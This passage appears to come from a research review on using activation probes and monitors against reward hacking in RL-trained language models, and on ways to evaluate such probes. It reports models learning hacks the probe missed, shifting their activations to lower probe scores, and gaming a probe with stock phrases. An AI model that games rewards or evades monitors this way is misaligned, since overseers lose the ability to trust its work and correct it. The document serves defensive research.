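The probe had itself learned a shortcut, rewarding phrases such as "step by step" because correct solutions in its training data tended to use them. Yeung and Ramaswamy tracked seven such phrases. After ordinary RL, 15% of responses contained at least three, and the number of them in a response correlated with correctness at 0.32. After the second probe-rewarded run, every response contained at least three, and the correlation was 0.03.

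They also tried multiplying the probe's score by the checker's, which limited the reward for a wrong answer to at most 0.1. Accuracy didn't collapse. This protects against a bad probe only if the checker is sound, because an exploit that the checker accepts still earns a reward whenever the probe scores it highly.

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) instead used probes to penalise suspected hacks. They trained Qwen3-4B ten times under each condition. On programming problems much like Wu and Tang's, the model still learned to hack in most runs despite a penalty from a probe or a language-model judge. The models first found hacks that the probe already missed. Later, their activations shifted so that the probe scored hacks lower than it would have scored the same text in the original model.

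A monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well its penalty worked. Simulated monitors that were right only 70% or 90% of the time, but whose random errors had no pattern to exploit, did at least as well as real monitors of equal or greater accuracy. With the 90% monitor, hacks received an average reward of about 0.8 and honest attempts about 1.25.

Wong and colleagues prevented the shift in activations by discarding flagged rollouts instead of penalising them, but the models still found hacks that the probe missed. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) prevents the shift by running the probe on a frozen copy of the model. A model could still fool that probe with its text, as the Countdown model did.

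Wu and Tang report that RL barely changed their directions (cosine similarity of at least 0.99), but they checked models trained without the penalty, which had no incentive to evade it. The lower hacking rates they report don't depend on the directions staying stable, because they identified hacks from the rewritten tests.

### What would show that a probe adds something?

An internal probe could help most when a shortcut and a genuine solution produce similar output, as when a model presents a memorised answer with made-up working. It could also help when the answer is hard to check, or when a model has learned an exploit that its current tasks don't trigger.

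To test this, a researcher needs labels that don't come from reading the output. Wang and colleagues' test, which replaces leaked answers, would provide them. The researcher should then run other detectors on the same labelled attempts, including a classifier trained on the text, a language-model judge and a truncation test.

Separate scores for an output check and a probe aren't enough to tell whether adding the probe helps. Suppose 100 of 1,000 attempts are hacks. The output check catches 80 and the probe catches 85, each with 45 false alarms. If 78 of the hacks they catch are the same, using both catches 87, with up to 90 false alarms. Lowering the output check's threshold until it raises 90 false alarms might catch 88 on its own.

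The test attempts should come from a new RL run, because hacks that emerge in training can differ from those in the probe's data. When Wong and colleagues trained a model to write biographies, their probe for invented facts caught 68% of those in the data it was trained on but only about 30% of those that emerged during RL. To test the probe as an early warning, the researcher should finalise it and its alarm threshold before the run begins, then compare its forecasts with the hacking rate in a large sample of outputs and with a behavioural forecast like EleutherAI's.
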